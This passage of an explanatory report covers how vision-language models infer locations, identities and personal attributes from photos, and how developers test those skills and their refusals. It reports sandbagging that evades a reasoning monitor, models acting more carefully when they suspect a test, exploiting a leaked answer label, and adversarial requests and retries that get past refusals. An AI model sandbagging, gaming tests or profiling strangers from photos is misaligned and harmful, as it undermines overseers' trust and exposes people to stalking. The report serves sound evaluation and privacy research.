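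As with geolocation, a model that rarely answers but is usually right when it does is of little use for targeting a particular person, unless more material on that person is available.

### Many photos of one person

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, studied what a model can infer from a set of photos. They recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, who each supplied ten photos and reported 12 attributes about themselves, including age, health, daily routine, income, occupation and personality type. Some volunteers submitted similar public images instead of their own.

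The researchers' agent, HolmesEye, divides the work between a VLM, which looks at the photos, and a language model, which reasons about the VLM's descriptions:

1. The VLM describes each photo separately.
2. It compares photos in groups of three, looking for links and differences.
3. The language model sorts these notes by attribute and makes a first set of guesses.
4. If a fact is still missing, it asks the VLM a specific question about all ten photos.
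5. It combines everything into a final profile.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HolmesEye scored 90.5%, compared with 79.7% when the same model received all ten photos at once with a carefully written prompt. Both methods used the same pictures, so the 10.8-point gain comes from how the agent organises the work. When HolmesEye did not compare photos with each other, its overall score fell to 84.9%, and its score for occupation fell from 94.3% to 79.6%.

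The researchers varied the number of photos but did not test single photos. With the simpler method, Claude scored 62.2% with five photos, 79.7% with ten and 80.1% with eleven. The volunteers had chosen their ten photos to hint at the attributes, so a random selection from someone's phone would probably reveal less per photo.

Fifty people with higher education, who could use search engines, averaged 75.5% on the same task, 15 points below HolmesEye. The gap was 8 points for age, sex and region, but 23 points for income, spending power and occupation. People took about eleven and a half minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took less than three and a half.

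These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Tömekçe and colleagues. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses on attributes such as income, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge how close guesses were on others, such as occupation. This probably explains much of the difference between HolmesEye's 93.6% for income and the best model's 50% in 2024. The lead over people is stronger evidence than the absolute scores, if the people's guesses and the system's were marked in the same way.

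Results are lower on whole photo albums. *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built albums for 50 synthetic people, averaging 733 pictures each, and gave AI systems automatically generated descriptions of the pictures. The best systems recovered about 61% of the facts about the owner. Only about one picture in eight held important evidence, and the evidence for a typical fact was spread over almost a year. The task may be harder with real photos, because 82% of the synthetic pictures contained readable text, compared with 17% in a check of ten real albums.

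In that check, ten volunteers each listed 12 facts that their own albums revealed, and 101 of the 120 facts required several photos. Someone who reviews each picture before posting it will miss most of these facts.

### Harmless details that combine

Inferred facts narrow a search just as clues in a photo's surroundings do, but each may be wrong. Suppose a VLM infers four facts about the owner of some photos, who lives in a city of 1,000,000 people.

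| Inferred fact | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1/2 | 500,000 |
| Age band | 15% | 75,000 |
| Occupation | 1% | 750 |
| Neighbourhood | 2% | 15 |

Fifteen people are few enough to check one by one. But the list contains the right person only if all four guesses are right. If each is right 80% of the time, the chance of this is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

In the other 59% of cases, the list does not include the right person. Leaving out the guess about occupation raises the chance of including them to 51%, but the list grows to 1,500 people.

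Both calculations assume independence, which is not quite realistic. If 10% of the people in that occupation live in the neighbourhood instead of 2%, 75 people remain. Errors can also occur together. For example, a model that mistakes a holiday flat for the owner's home may get both the neighbourhood and the occupation wrong. When this happens, all four guesses are right more than 41% of the time.

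The risk framework by Tsaprazlis and colleagues is meant to measure how details in a photo combine. It scores each photo from 0 to 1, with weights of 330, 30, 5 and 1 for details at its four levels, from most to least identifying. With these weights, one detail at a higher level outweighs any combination of details from the levels below.

Under this rule, a photo that reveals only a postcode, a date of birth and a gender scores no more than about 0.51, below any photo that shows a full name. Yet those three facts together are enough to identify most Americans, while thousands of people may share a common name. The score therefore reflects how sensitive each detail is better than how much a combination of details narrows down who the person could be.

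The framework still helped models recognise risk. Gemini 3 Flash put 40% of the photos at the right level without guidance and 70% when the prompt explained the levels. With further training, a version of Qwen3-VL small enough to run on a user's device improved from 31% to 63%. A phone could use such a model to warn its owner before a photo leaves the device, but at this accuracy it would misjudge many photos.

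### Supported and ungrounded inferences

OpenAI calls a conclusion that the image and text do not justify an "ungrounded inference." Its examples include asking a model which of the people in a picture is more dangerous, or what a woman's job is when only her appearance is visible. If she is wearing a badge with her job title, the image can justify an answer about her job.

Whether a photo supports an inference is separate from whether the inference is true. A reasonable inference from a badge in a photo may be wrong because the badge belongs to a colleague. A guess that a well-dressed man is a lawyer may be right, although nothing in the picture justifies it. Accuracy scores count such lucky guesses as successes, so they don't measure how often the photo supports a model's inferences.

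Zhang and colleagues recorded examples of how weak these reasons can be. One video panned slowly over stone railings and reflections in water. The model inferred that its creator was female, partly on the assumption that this style is more common among women, and single because no companion or relative appeared. A partner's absence from a video is very weak evidence that the creator is single, since the partner may have been at work or holding the camera.

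Asking a model for its evidence does not reliably solve this problem. In *PAL-Bench*, the photos the best system cited for its correct claims scored only 0.42 out of 1 for how well they supported those claims. Zhang and colleagues compared the objects a model named as evidence with the objects that changed its accuracy when obscured. The two agreed fairly well for gender (correlation of 0.71) but poorly for occupation (0.35).

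A model's stated confidence also doesn't reliably indicate whether its inference is correct. When inferring gender, Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually more confident in its correct answers if it was given sampled frames, but not if it was given the full video. Qwen2.5-VL-72B tended to be more confident about occupation when it was wrong.

### Why a wrong profile can do as much harm

A wrong inference can have the same consequences as a correct one, because people act on a profile if they believe it. Suppose a model infers poor health from a walking frame in an applicant's photo, and a recruiter rejects her because of it. She misses out on the job whether the frame is hers or her mother's. She could easily correct a wrong inference, but only if someone told her about it.

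Zhang and colleagues give the example that a wrong profile can keep someone from seeing advertisements for well-paid jobs or financial products. They also warn that a correct profile can lead a service to show a person only what matches it. Profiling may also reveal what a person wanted to keep private, or stigmatize them for a trait they don't have.

A model that relies on stereotypes makes more mistakes about some people than others. If nine in ten nurses are women, a model that infers "female" from every nurse's uniform is right 90% of the time but wrong about every male nurse. A high average score can therefore hide a group for whom the model almost always fails. Liu and colleagues found a bias of this kind in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which too often placed people in higher social and economic classes. A charity that used such a model to decide who needs help would overlook some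 people in need.

Early versions of GPT-4V produced stereotypes when testers asked them to choose between options and explain the choice. When asked to advise a woman in a picture, one version focused on her weight. OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences about people. It called this approach conservative and said it hoped to allow answers in low-risk situations later.

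People use stereotypes too. Participants in the video study guessed that 16% of the creators worked in marketing or sales, when fewer than 2% did, and their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy. But they disagreed widely, so one viewer might misjudge a person whom the next would judge correctly. If many companies use the same model, it may repeat the same mistake about the same person.

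## How developers find out what a model can do

Developers can test only for skills that somebody has thought of. Before releasing GPT-4V in 2023, OpenAI measured how well it recognised people's gender, race and age in photos, because researchers already knew that older vision systems made biased mistakes at this task. The published tests did not cover guessing someone's income from a picture of their living room. Tömekçe and colleagues measured that skill the following year, when the public had been using the model for months.

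Developers also learn about their models by using them. In May 2025, a month after o3 came out, an OpenAI speaker said the company was in the "very, very early stages of figuring out what these models can do" (Via Satellite, *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models*, 2025).

Some ways of searching for unknown skills work as soon as training ends, while others need a few hundred or a few million users. The later methods find skills that the earlier ones miss, but by then people may have been misusing those skills for some time.

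### Broad benchmarks

The quickest way to look for a new model's skills is to run it on many existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Radford and colleagues ran CLIP on more than 30 of them in 2021, including tests of text recognition and geolocation. For geolocation, they used CLIP's vectors to match each photo in a small standard set of travel photos to the most similar of a million photos with known locations, then guessed that location. The guess was within 1 km for 13.9% of the photos, close to the results of several systems built for the task.

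CLIP was unusually easy to explore because its users define the categories in plain words. Someone who has sorted images into fish and other animals can add "shark" and "haddock" without further training, and can add people's names just as easily. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP with names on about 8,000 photos of celebrities. It did worse than commercial face recognition, but a comparison with guessing is more useful for finding an unplanned skill. CLIP was about 59 times as accurate as chance with 100 names to choose from, and 433 times as accurate with 1,000.

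The team's surveillance test used 515 security camera images from 12 video sequences, with at least six descriptions to choose from for each image. CLIP's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 51.1% when the options included a description that was close but wrong. It chose that description in 40.7% of cases, which accounts for the whole drop, so it apparently recognised the general scene as often as before.

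Benchmarks miss skills for which nobody has collected examples with answers. Celebrity photos with names were available because researchers had worked on face recognition for years. Tömekçe and colleagues had to make their own collection of images labelled with facts about their owners. The labelling took only about 40 hours, so the amount of work was probably not why others hadn't done it.

### Expert red teaming

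In red teaming, people try to make a model fail or cause harm, and they can follow up on anything that surprises them. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4V. Testers with medical training found that the model could get left and right wrong on a scan, which by convention shows the patient as if facing the viewer. Other testers found that it gave the medieval meaning of the Templar cross but missed its use by present-day hate groups. It also sometimes merged two neighbouring labels in a scientific diagram into a term that does not exist. At most, a benchmark would have recorded these as wrong answers, without showing the reason for them.

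A red team's findings depend largely on who is in it. OpenAI reported red-team findings in six areas, including medical advice, disinformation and hateful content. None concerned locating or naming people, although OpenAI tested both separately. It reported the areas where the feedback was especially useful, so the experts may have tested others too.

Anthropic's overview of its safety practices, updated in July 2026, lists emergent capabilities among the things its red teams look for. Outside experts also test topics from its usage policy in depth. The overview is most specific about dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control of AI systems. It also mentions child safety, discrimination and elections, but not locating or identifying people. The usage policy tests may well cover those skills, but a red team with limited time will probably spend most of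 it on the dangers that could stop a release.

### Small early releases

A small release brings in people who have their own reasons to use the model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and gave the first outsiders access in March 2023, half a year before the wide release. Be My Eyes, which makes Be My AI, began with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. In a separate alpha test, more than a thousand people used the model over three months.

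The blind testers relied on the model in situations where a sighted tester would have looked for themselves. One reported that it had very confidently listed an item that was not on a menu. The testers asked so insistently to hear what people looked like that OpenAI began designing a way for Be My AI to describe faces without naming anyone.

The number of testers limits what a small release can find. If a use occurs independently to a fraction p of people, the chance that at least one of n testers tries it is

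1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a use occurs to one person in 5,000, the chance that at least one tester will try it is 18% with 1,000 testers and 96% with 16,000, the number who were testing Be My AI by September 2023. Among 100 million users, about 20,000 would try it.

The 96% is too high, because the formula holds only if testers resemble later users. People who joined a trial to have their surroundings described had little reason to check whether the model could find a stranger's house. Someone who wants to track down an ex-partner is also unlikely to try it in a trial the developer is watching. Small releases are therefore better for finding everyday problems than for finding deliberate misuse.

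### Analysis of real traffic

Testers don't report everything they do, so developers also study what people ask. OpenAI sampled prompts from the alpha test in July and August 2023. In 20% of them, users wanted a general explanation or description of an image and asked questions such as "where" or "who is this?" This group also includes questions about objects such as kitchen gadgets, so the figure does not show how many users wanted a name or a location. But questions about people and places were evidently common enough for OpenAI to give them as typical examples.

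OpenAI took the sample to study person identification, medical advice and the solving of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A closer breakdown also showed requests about diagnoses and medication, and several privacy concerns. OpenAI used the results to improve its tests. It looked for CAPTCHAs among prompts similar to "solve this puzzle", a method that works only if somebody can guess how users will word a request.

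Reading people's conversations to find privacy risks is itself a privacy risk. In December 2024, Anthropic published Clio, a system that tries to avoid this. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then converts the summaries into vectors, groups similar ones and has Claude write a title and description for each group. It drops groups that come from too few users, and analysts work with the remaining groups.

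Clio starts from the conversations instead of a list of concerns, so it can find uses that nobody expected. In a test on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations, it recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Among a million real conversations with Claude, the most common use was building web and mobile apps, at a little over 10%. Clio also helped expose a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own. When Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, it used Clio to look for skills and harms that its earlier tests had missed.

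The rule that protects users also hides rare misuse. If one person asks about pictures of an ex-partner's flat, Clio may put the conversation in a large group about travel photos, or in a group too small to show. Developers who let people download their models have a bigger problem, because they receive no traffic from copies that run on other people's computers.

### Automated exploration by another model

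A model can also search for skills without waiting for users. *Automated Capability Discovery* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method in which one model acts as a scientist and invents a task, with instructions and a way to score the answers. A second model, which may be a copy of the first, attempts the task. The scientist model then sees the earlier results and proposes a new task that is different in an interesting way. With models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, this produced thousands of distinct tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of areas of skill and failure. In surveys, people largely agreed with the automatic scores.

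Images make this harder, because the scientist model needs pictures with known answers. Street View can provide these for geolocation, since every view comes with coordinates. A program could check thousands of kinds of scene and report those that a model locates surprisingly well. No public archive links homes to salaries, so the same approach isn't available for income. Synthetic people like those in *PAL-Bench* fill this gap only partly, because their photos contain only the clues the designers thought to include.

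Refusals can also hide the skills a developer is searching for, so the developer will learn more by running the search before refusal training or on a version of the model without that training.

### What users found in April 2025

After a model is released, many more people try it on many more tasks. Within about a day of o3's release on 16 April 2025, users had made a game of asking it where their photos were taken. TechSpot reported that they gave it everything from restaurant menus to selfies. An example in OpenAI's launch announcement seems to have started the craze, according to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*.

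The users had noticed an existing skill. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4V's ability to locate photos in 2023, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was good at it. The news site TechCrunch compared GPT-4o with o3, and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* reports its finding that GPT-4o gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. The public had therefore had a model that could locate many photos for almost a year, but the skill had drawn much less attention. Even a large number of users may not reveal a skill early if few of them think to try it.

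OpenAI's published assessment had not kept up with its models' ability to work out where photos were taken since 2023, when GPT-4V seldom identified a location more precisely than the city. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that neither model reached its "High" threshold in any of three tracked categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can therefore become much better at locating homes without affecting the result. TechCrunch noted that the safety report did not address finding locations from photos.

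PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) printed OpenAI's reply to TechCrunch. OpenAI presented the skill as useful for accessibility, research and "identifying locations in emergency response". The company said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images. It also said it monitored for and acted against abuse of its privacy rules.

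These safeguards do not clearly apply to a photo that shows only a place. The Vox writer Kelsey Piper gave o3 a picture of a beach with sand, waves and a cloudy sky, and it correctly guessed where her family was on holiday. Piper argued that a stalker needs only the location, according to PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo, Is There Any Hope for Vacation*. Surfers told her that the waves, the sand and the slope of the beach all contain information, but a red team without that knowledge might well have considered the picture harmless.

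One beach is little evidence of how often o3 succeeds, and the posts that spread online are a biased sample because correct guesses make better stories than wrong ones. Ten days after the release, Willison published his full test, including o3's wrong first guess. A developer can learn more from a report like that than from many screenshots of correct answers.

### The Meta AI case

In early September 2026 Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted an Instagram video of herself and one of her young daughters singing in the car. She did not mention the girl's name. Under the copy of the video on Facebook, Meta's built-in AI suggested that viewers ask it, "Who's the child passenger?" When Robins clicked on the question, the answer named both her daughters, including the one who was not in the video, according to *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*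 (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The AI went on to suggest questions about the girls' ages, then about where Robins lived.

The video seems to have done little more than prompt the first question. The names and ages apparently came from years of posts on Meta's platforms, mostly by relatives, including a grandmother's post about a newborn. The video had no location attached. According to Robins's account in Tech Times UK's *Are You F***ing Kidding Me?* (2026), the assistant got the location by combining older posts about places where she had lived with newer information. None of this required the model to match the girl's face or recognise a street, so the case is weak evidence about either skill.

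Robins also said the assistant had shown her a photo she had deleted years earlier. The OECD's *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children from Social Media* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, presents this as fact. But the claim depends on her memory, and a relative may have kept a copy online.

Meta said the assistant's answers use information the user can already see. If so, a stranger might have received less information than Robins did, because she can probably see posts that her relatives share only with family and friends. For any posts that were public, the assistant would have saved a stranger from reading through years of birthday greetings.

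Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom's approach to online privacy* (2026) reports that Meta said it had "missed the mark" in showing Robins the suggested questions and had fixed the issue that prompted them. The fix concerns only the suggestions. Meta did not announce any limit on what the assistant may put together when a user types the same question unprompted.

A test of the model alone would probably have missed this problem. Meta intended the assistant to provide more information about posts, partly by suggesting questions. The problem arose when the feature treated a child in a video like any other subject viewers might want to know about. Testers could have found this before release by trying the finished product on ordinary family accounts.

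Robins had only a few hundred followers when she described all this in a video, which then went viral. People whose complaints don't spread need another way to reach the developer. Anthropic has an email address for safety issues and pays outsiders for certain discoveries, but the payment programmes it describes cover security flaws and weaknesses in its classifiers, not the discovery that a model is unexpectedly good at reading reflections. The people most at risk often have nothing to report, because they don't see the conversations in which strangers ask about their photos.

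### When the model stays the same

A test result holds for a model with particular inputs and tools. If a developer changes either, the result may be out of date even though the model is the same.

A model may fail to name the town in a photo of a small shop because it received too few pixels to read the sign, because it read the sign but never learned where the shop is, or because it had all the information and reasoned badly. Higher resolution can fix the first problem and web search the second, both without any further training. For instance, a tester who found distant number plates illegible at OpenAI's "high" setting would have to test again at the current default, which can make each character more than twice as wide in pixels.

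A model's abilities also depend on how many images it can accept at once and what personal data it can access. Most of the facts in the *PAL-Bench* check of real albums required several photos, so single-photo tests are a poor guide to a service that accepts many. Meta's assistant could answer questions about Robins's daughters because it could search her family's posts.

Developers cannot repeat the whole search for every setup. If a user can switch k tools on or off, there are 2ᵏ combinations, so five tools give 32. It would be sensible to start by repeating tasks that the model failed because it lacked something the new setup provides. Testers would need to record why the model failed each task, since a benchmark score does not show the reason.

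Repeating old tests is not enough when a model gains a tool, because the tool can also give it a new way to do a task. For example, reverse image search can let a model name people whose faces it cannot recognize on its own, but a face recognition test run without the tool would give the same score as before.

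## Testing abilities and refusals before release

Once developers know that a model can locate photos or name people, they can measure the skill before release. A complete test needs four measurements, because a model can do well on one and badly on the others. The table uses geolocation as an example.

| Measurement | Version of the model | Example task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Refusals removed | Locate new photos of volunteers' homes | Share of guesses within 1 km |
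| Propensity | Release version | Requests to find a stranger's home, some plain and some designed to get past refusals | Share the model declines |
| Over-refusal | Release version | Harmless questions about landmarks or the user's own holiday photos | Share the model wrongly declines |
| Whole product | Release version with search, memory and other tools | The same requests on ordinary accounts | Share that end with a stranger's address |

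### Why refusals hide the ability

If a model declines a share r of requests and answers the rest with accuracy a, its overall accuracy is

(1 − r) · a

Suppose one model can recognise 90% of the people in a test and another can recognise 10%. If both decline 98% of requests, their overall accuracy is 1.8% and 0.2%. Both look harmless, but once a user gets past the refusals, the first will name nine times as many people as the second.

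GPT-4V's score of 0% for naming people is poor evidence of its ability, since the model declined more than 98% of the requests. A model that recognised nobody would score 20% by guessing among the five names offered. OpenAI also published charts of how well the model could match a person to a reference picture and name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture. These charts are better evidence of its ability. They presumably date from before refusal training, since the model named almost nobody afterwards.

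Developers can measure capability directly by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several such versions, and of versions with full safety training, for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Anthropic based its assessment on the highest score that any version reached. This is sensible because the helpful-only version does not always do best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the standard version scored 0.40 in a test of predicting protein function, while a helpful-only version scored 0.35. A helpful-only version used to test identification would name strangers for anyone who had access to it, so a developer would have to limit that access.

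Without a helpful-only version of a model, a tester can still work out a range for its ability. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge in biology. Astra got 38 right, or 63.3%. OpenAI then counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, which added 16 questions and raised the score to 54, or 90%. Astra's true ability lies between the two scores. Leaving those 16 questions out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, but this assumes that they were no harder than the rest. For GPT-4V's identification test, the same method would give a range from 0% to at least 98%, which is too wide to be useful.

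A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. These results are evidence of what Astra can do on instruction and give no particular reason to think that it hides its skill with photos. But because a model can sandbag, a low capability score is weaker evidence than a high one.

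Low scores can also have more ordinary causes, such as a shrunken image or a missing tool. OpenAI treats its own capability scores as lower bounds because better prompts, better tools or further training could raise them.

### Plain, adversarial and harmless requests

A plain request openly asks for the name or address of the person in a photo, while an adversarial request tries to get past the model's refusals. With a VLM, the harmful part of an adversarial request can be in the picture instead of the text. OpenAI tested GPT-4V for this by turning harmful text requests into screenshots, and the model and its surrounding safeguards together declined all of them.

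A model's score on an adversarial test depends heavily on which model the attacks were designed to defeat. For one of Astra's tests, automated attackers wrote requests meant to defeat earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the requests about high-risk biology, and Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI expected the older model to do badly because the attacks targeted models like it. Attacks designed for Astra would probably succeed more often. To check that Astra had not only learned to spot familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the requests from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training.

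The same test should include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because a model that declines everything would otherwise get a perfect score. For coding, for example, Anthropic gives its models 61 forbidden requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses. It runs each request ten times.

Photos are harder to test this way because harmful and harmless requests can use the same words. A woman with an old print of her grandfather's house and a man looking for his ex-wife might both ask, "Where is this?" Testers have to distinguish the two cases through the picture or the earlier conversation. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 include a separate set of requests with ambiguous context. OpenAI's over-refusal score for o3 combines all topics, so it does not show how often the model declined harmless questions about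 people in photos.

Testers also need to decide what counts as a failure. Since the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI has trained its models to give as much help as its policy allows instead of simply answering or declining. Its tests check whether an answer breaks the policy, so a partial answer can pass. This works reasonably well for names, since an answer either contains the right name or does not. But one answer about a place may give the country and another the street, so a geolocation test should record the distance between the guess and the true location, as academic benchmarks do.

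### Testing with tools

A model that declines to recognise a face may still run an image search and repeat the name from a caption. Testers who read only the final answer can miss a failed search for somebody's address. In tests of Astra as an agent, OpenAI graded the model's actions as well as its final response.

A model with search may find the test photo online together with its location, and so score well without using the skill the test was meant to measure. In one of GPT-5's biology tests, OpenAI excluded search results from a list of blocked websites, used a classifier to flag cheating and reviewed the flagged cases by hand. In a privacy test, though, finding the photo online is part of the danger, so the developer should run the test both with and without search. Unpublished photos help to separate finding a photo online from working out where it was taken, because the model can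 look up a shop in the background but cannot find the photo itself.

Tests that use direct requests also miss cases in which a model reveals private information without being asked. With users' permission, a developer could look for these cases by having a new model respond to old conversations about photos and counting how often it mentions a location or an illness that nobody asked about. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and checked Astra's responses for misbehaviour.

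Even a replay differs from real use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its refusal scores will be somewhat too high.

People can also test the finished product. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, and some of them worked directly in ChatGPT. As a test, one group of 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to plan violent attacks. Their topics included the security of sensitive places and personnel, which is close to tracking someone down. They judged GPT-5's reasoning model safer than o3 in 65% of comparisons, but this figure covers all their topics, so it is weak evidence about finding people.

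### Building a private set of photos

Public photos are the easiest to obtain, but they are a poor choice for these tests because a model may have seen them in training, along with their captions. OpenAI tested GPT-4V on public collections of celebrities' faces, pictures of members of the US Congress and public sets of street images.

A model's memory of its training data can raise its test scores. Astra scored 100% on a hacking test that used known flaws in web browser software, but OpenAI suspected that its memory of old flaws had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. On a new set of flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, its success rate was 31.5%. The two tests probably score partial progress differently, so memory may explain only part of the gap.

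Testing whether a model can name or locate private people requires photos of private people. OpenAI used pictures of its employees for this in 2023, and its system card does not mention their consent. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer. Staff at a technology company probably have more pictures and professional profiles online than most people, so they represent the public poorly.

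A developer could instead build a set with volunteers:

1. Recruit people from outside the company, including some from villages and some with almost no pictures online.
2. Explain what a model might infer from their photos, including things they did not mean to reveal, and let them withdraw a photo at any time.
3. Get consent from everyone recognisable in the picture, or pose the scene with people who have agreed, as Luo and colleagues did for many of their photos in California.
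4. Have the volunteers write down the true answers, such as the location or their income, before any model sees the photos.
5. Delete the photos and answers on an agreed date.

The volunteers without pictures online are a check for false names. A model should be unable to name them from their faces, so any name it gives is probably a guess.

Keeping the photos out of training takes continuing effort. The volunteers should take new pictures and never post them, and the developer should store them apart from any data it collects for training. Before training the next model, the developer can also compute a fingerprint of each picture and search the training data for matches. The fingerprint should reflect how the picture looks, because a fingerprint of the exact file changes when someone resizes the picture. Photos that testers have sent to another company's service are no longer fully private,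 so the developer should replace part of the set regularly.

A test can also give away its own answers. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find the working proteins among five candidates without being told how many worked. A label in the test's software contained "single_true", and some earlier versions of Astra used it to infer that only one did. In a geolocation test, a street name in the file name or GPS data left in the file would reveal the location.

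Running the test without the pictures is a good way to find such leaks. If a model still scores well on a geolocation test without the photos, it is getting the answers from the questions or from the choice of places. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts to measure deception. It classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning model. A model like o3 would evidently give many confident answers about photos it had never received.

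### Scores for o3 and the effect of trying again

In the 2023 tests, GPT-4V declined almost every identification request and every request for an ungrounded inference.

In April 2025, OpenAI published separate scores for plain and adversarial requests. The table shows the share of requests each model declined, with the older o1 for comparison.

| Test | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, plain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
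| Identification, adversarial | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Ungrounded inference, plain | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The three models performed about the same on the plain identification test. However, o1 failed to decline 23% of adversarial requests, compared with 5% for o3. OpenAI did not explain how it made the requests adversarial or how many it used.

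A score of 0.95 sounds reassuring, but users can try again. If a model declines a share s of requests and each try is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is

1 − sᵏ

A user who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting past o3's refusals at least once, and about a 93% chance (1 − 0.77¹⁰) of getting past o1's.

Real tries are not independent, so these figures are only illustrations. If o3 always failed to decline the same five requests out of 100 and always declined the other 95, repeating a request would leave the chance of a failure at 5%. But a user who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Testers can measure the effect of repeating a request by running every request several times.

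They can also measure the effect of repeated attempts directly. Anthropic reports the chance that an attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a test in which attackers hide instructions in emails and web pages. Within 15 attempts, the chance was 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. In the documents discussed here, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports such a figure for identifying people.

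A measured rate is also less certain when the test is small. If o3's 0.95 came from 100 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. The chance of at least one failure in ten tries would then be between about 20% and 70%.

Finally, a model fails this test whenever it doesn't decline, even if it names the wrong person. If a model answers 5% of adversarial requests and recognises 80% of the faces in them, it gives the right name in 4% of requests. If it recognises only 2% of the faces, then out of 1,000 requests it answers 50, giving one right name and 49 wrong or useless answers. The harm in the second case comes mainly from false identification, and the developer can't tell which case applies without a capability test.

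### How much a perfect score proves

The scores of 1.00 on plain identification requests need the same caution. OpenAI rounds to two decimal places, so a true score of 0.995, or one failure in 200 requests, would also appear as 1.00.

Even if a model makes no mistakes at all in a test, its true failure rate may be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

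(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The shortcut 3/n is slightly too high for small tests, so the value for ten tests comes from the exact formula. OpenAI ran ten manual tests of whether ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, would decline to make decisions about housing, jobs or credit from highly sensitive personal data. The agent passed all ten. This result is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

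Widely used products need much larger tests. If a service receives a million identification requests a month, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a month. This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. If a test leaves out the difficult requests, adding more of the same kind it already has will not fix it.

OpenAI's tests with text show how much the kind of request matters. o3 scored 1.00 on both categories of sensitive personal data in the standard set. On a set of long conversations modelled on real use, it scored 0.925 across all privacy categories, and ChatGPT agent scored 0.932. OpenAI made this second set difficult on purpose, so the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower. Still, the perfect scores for identification came from plain requests and might fall similarly over a long conversation about a photo.

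### What later system cards report

OpenAI used a new kind of privacy test for ChatGPT agent, measuring whether it refused privacy-invasive tasks. OpenAI's policy barred the agent from searching the web for personal data that people strongly expect to remain private, or inferring such data from what it found. The agent correctly declined 98.5% of the privacy-invasive tasks. This test is closer to the real danger than asking a model for a name, because an agent can use the name to find an address. But OpenAI did not report the number of tasks or the share that began with a photo.

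OpenAI introduced a new set of image tests with six categories: hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. The agent scored between 0.979 and 0.995. None of the categories covers identifying people, making ungrounded inferences or working out where a photo was taken.

The same image tests have stayed in use since. OpenAI ran them on GPT-5 in August 2025, and the safety evaluations chapter of that model's system card has no test of identification or ungrounded inference. In September 2026, the vision section of Astra's card again consisted of these tests. The rest of the card, including later additions on the smaller GPT-6 models and an always-on agent, also has no test of identification, ungrounded inference or geolocation.

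OpenAI has not explained the change in these documents. It often retires a test once its models score almost perfectly, and this may have happened with plain identification requests. Near-perfect scores would not explain why OpenAI dropped the adversarial tests, on which o3 still failed 5% of the time for identification and 8% for ungrounded inference.

OpenAI may well continue to run such tests internally. Astra is also much harder to trick than its predecessors on other topics, so it may do better than o3 on adversarial identification requests. But the public has no score to check this, and it has even less information about geolocation. OpenAI last reported geolocation results when its models could seldom place a photo more precisely than the correct city.

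### Anthropic's published tests

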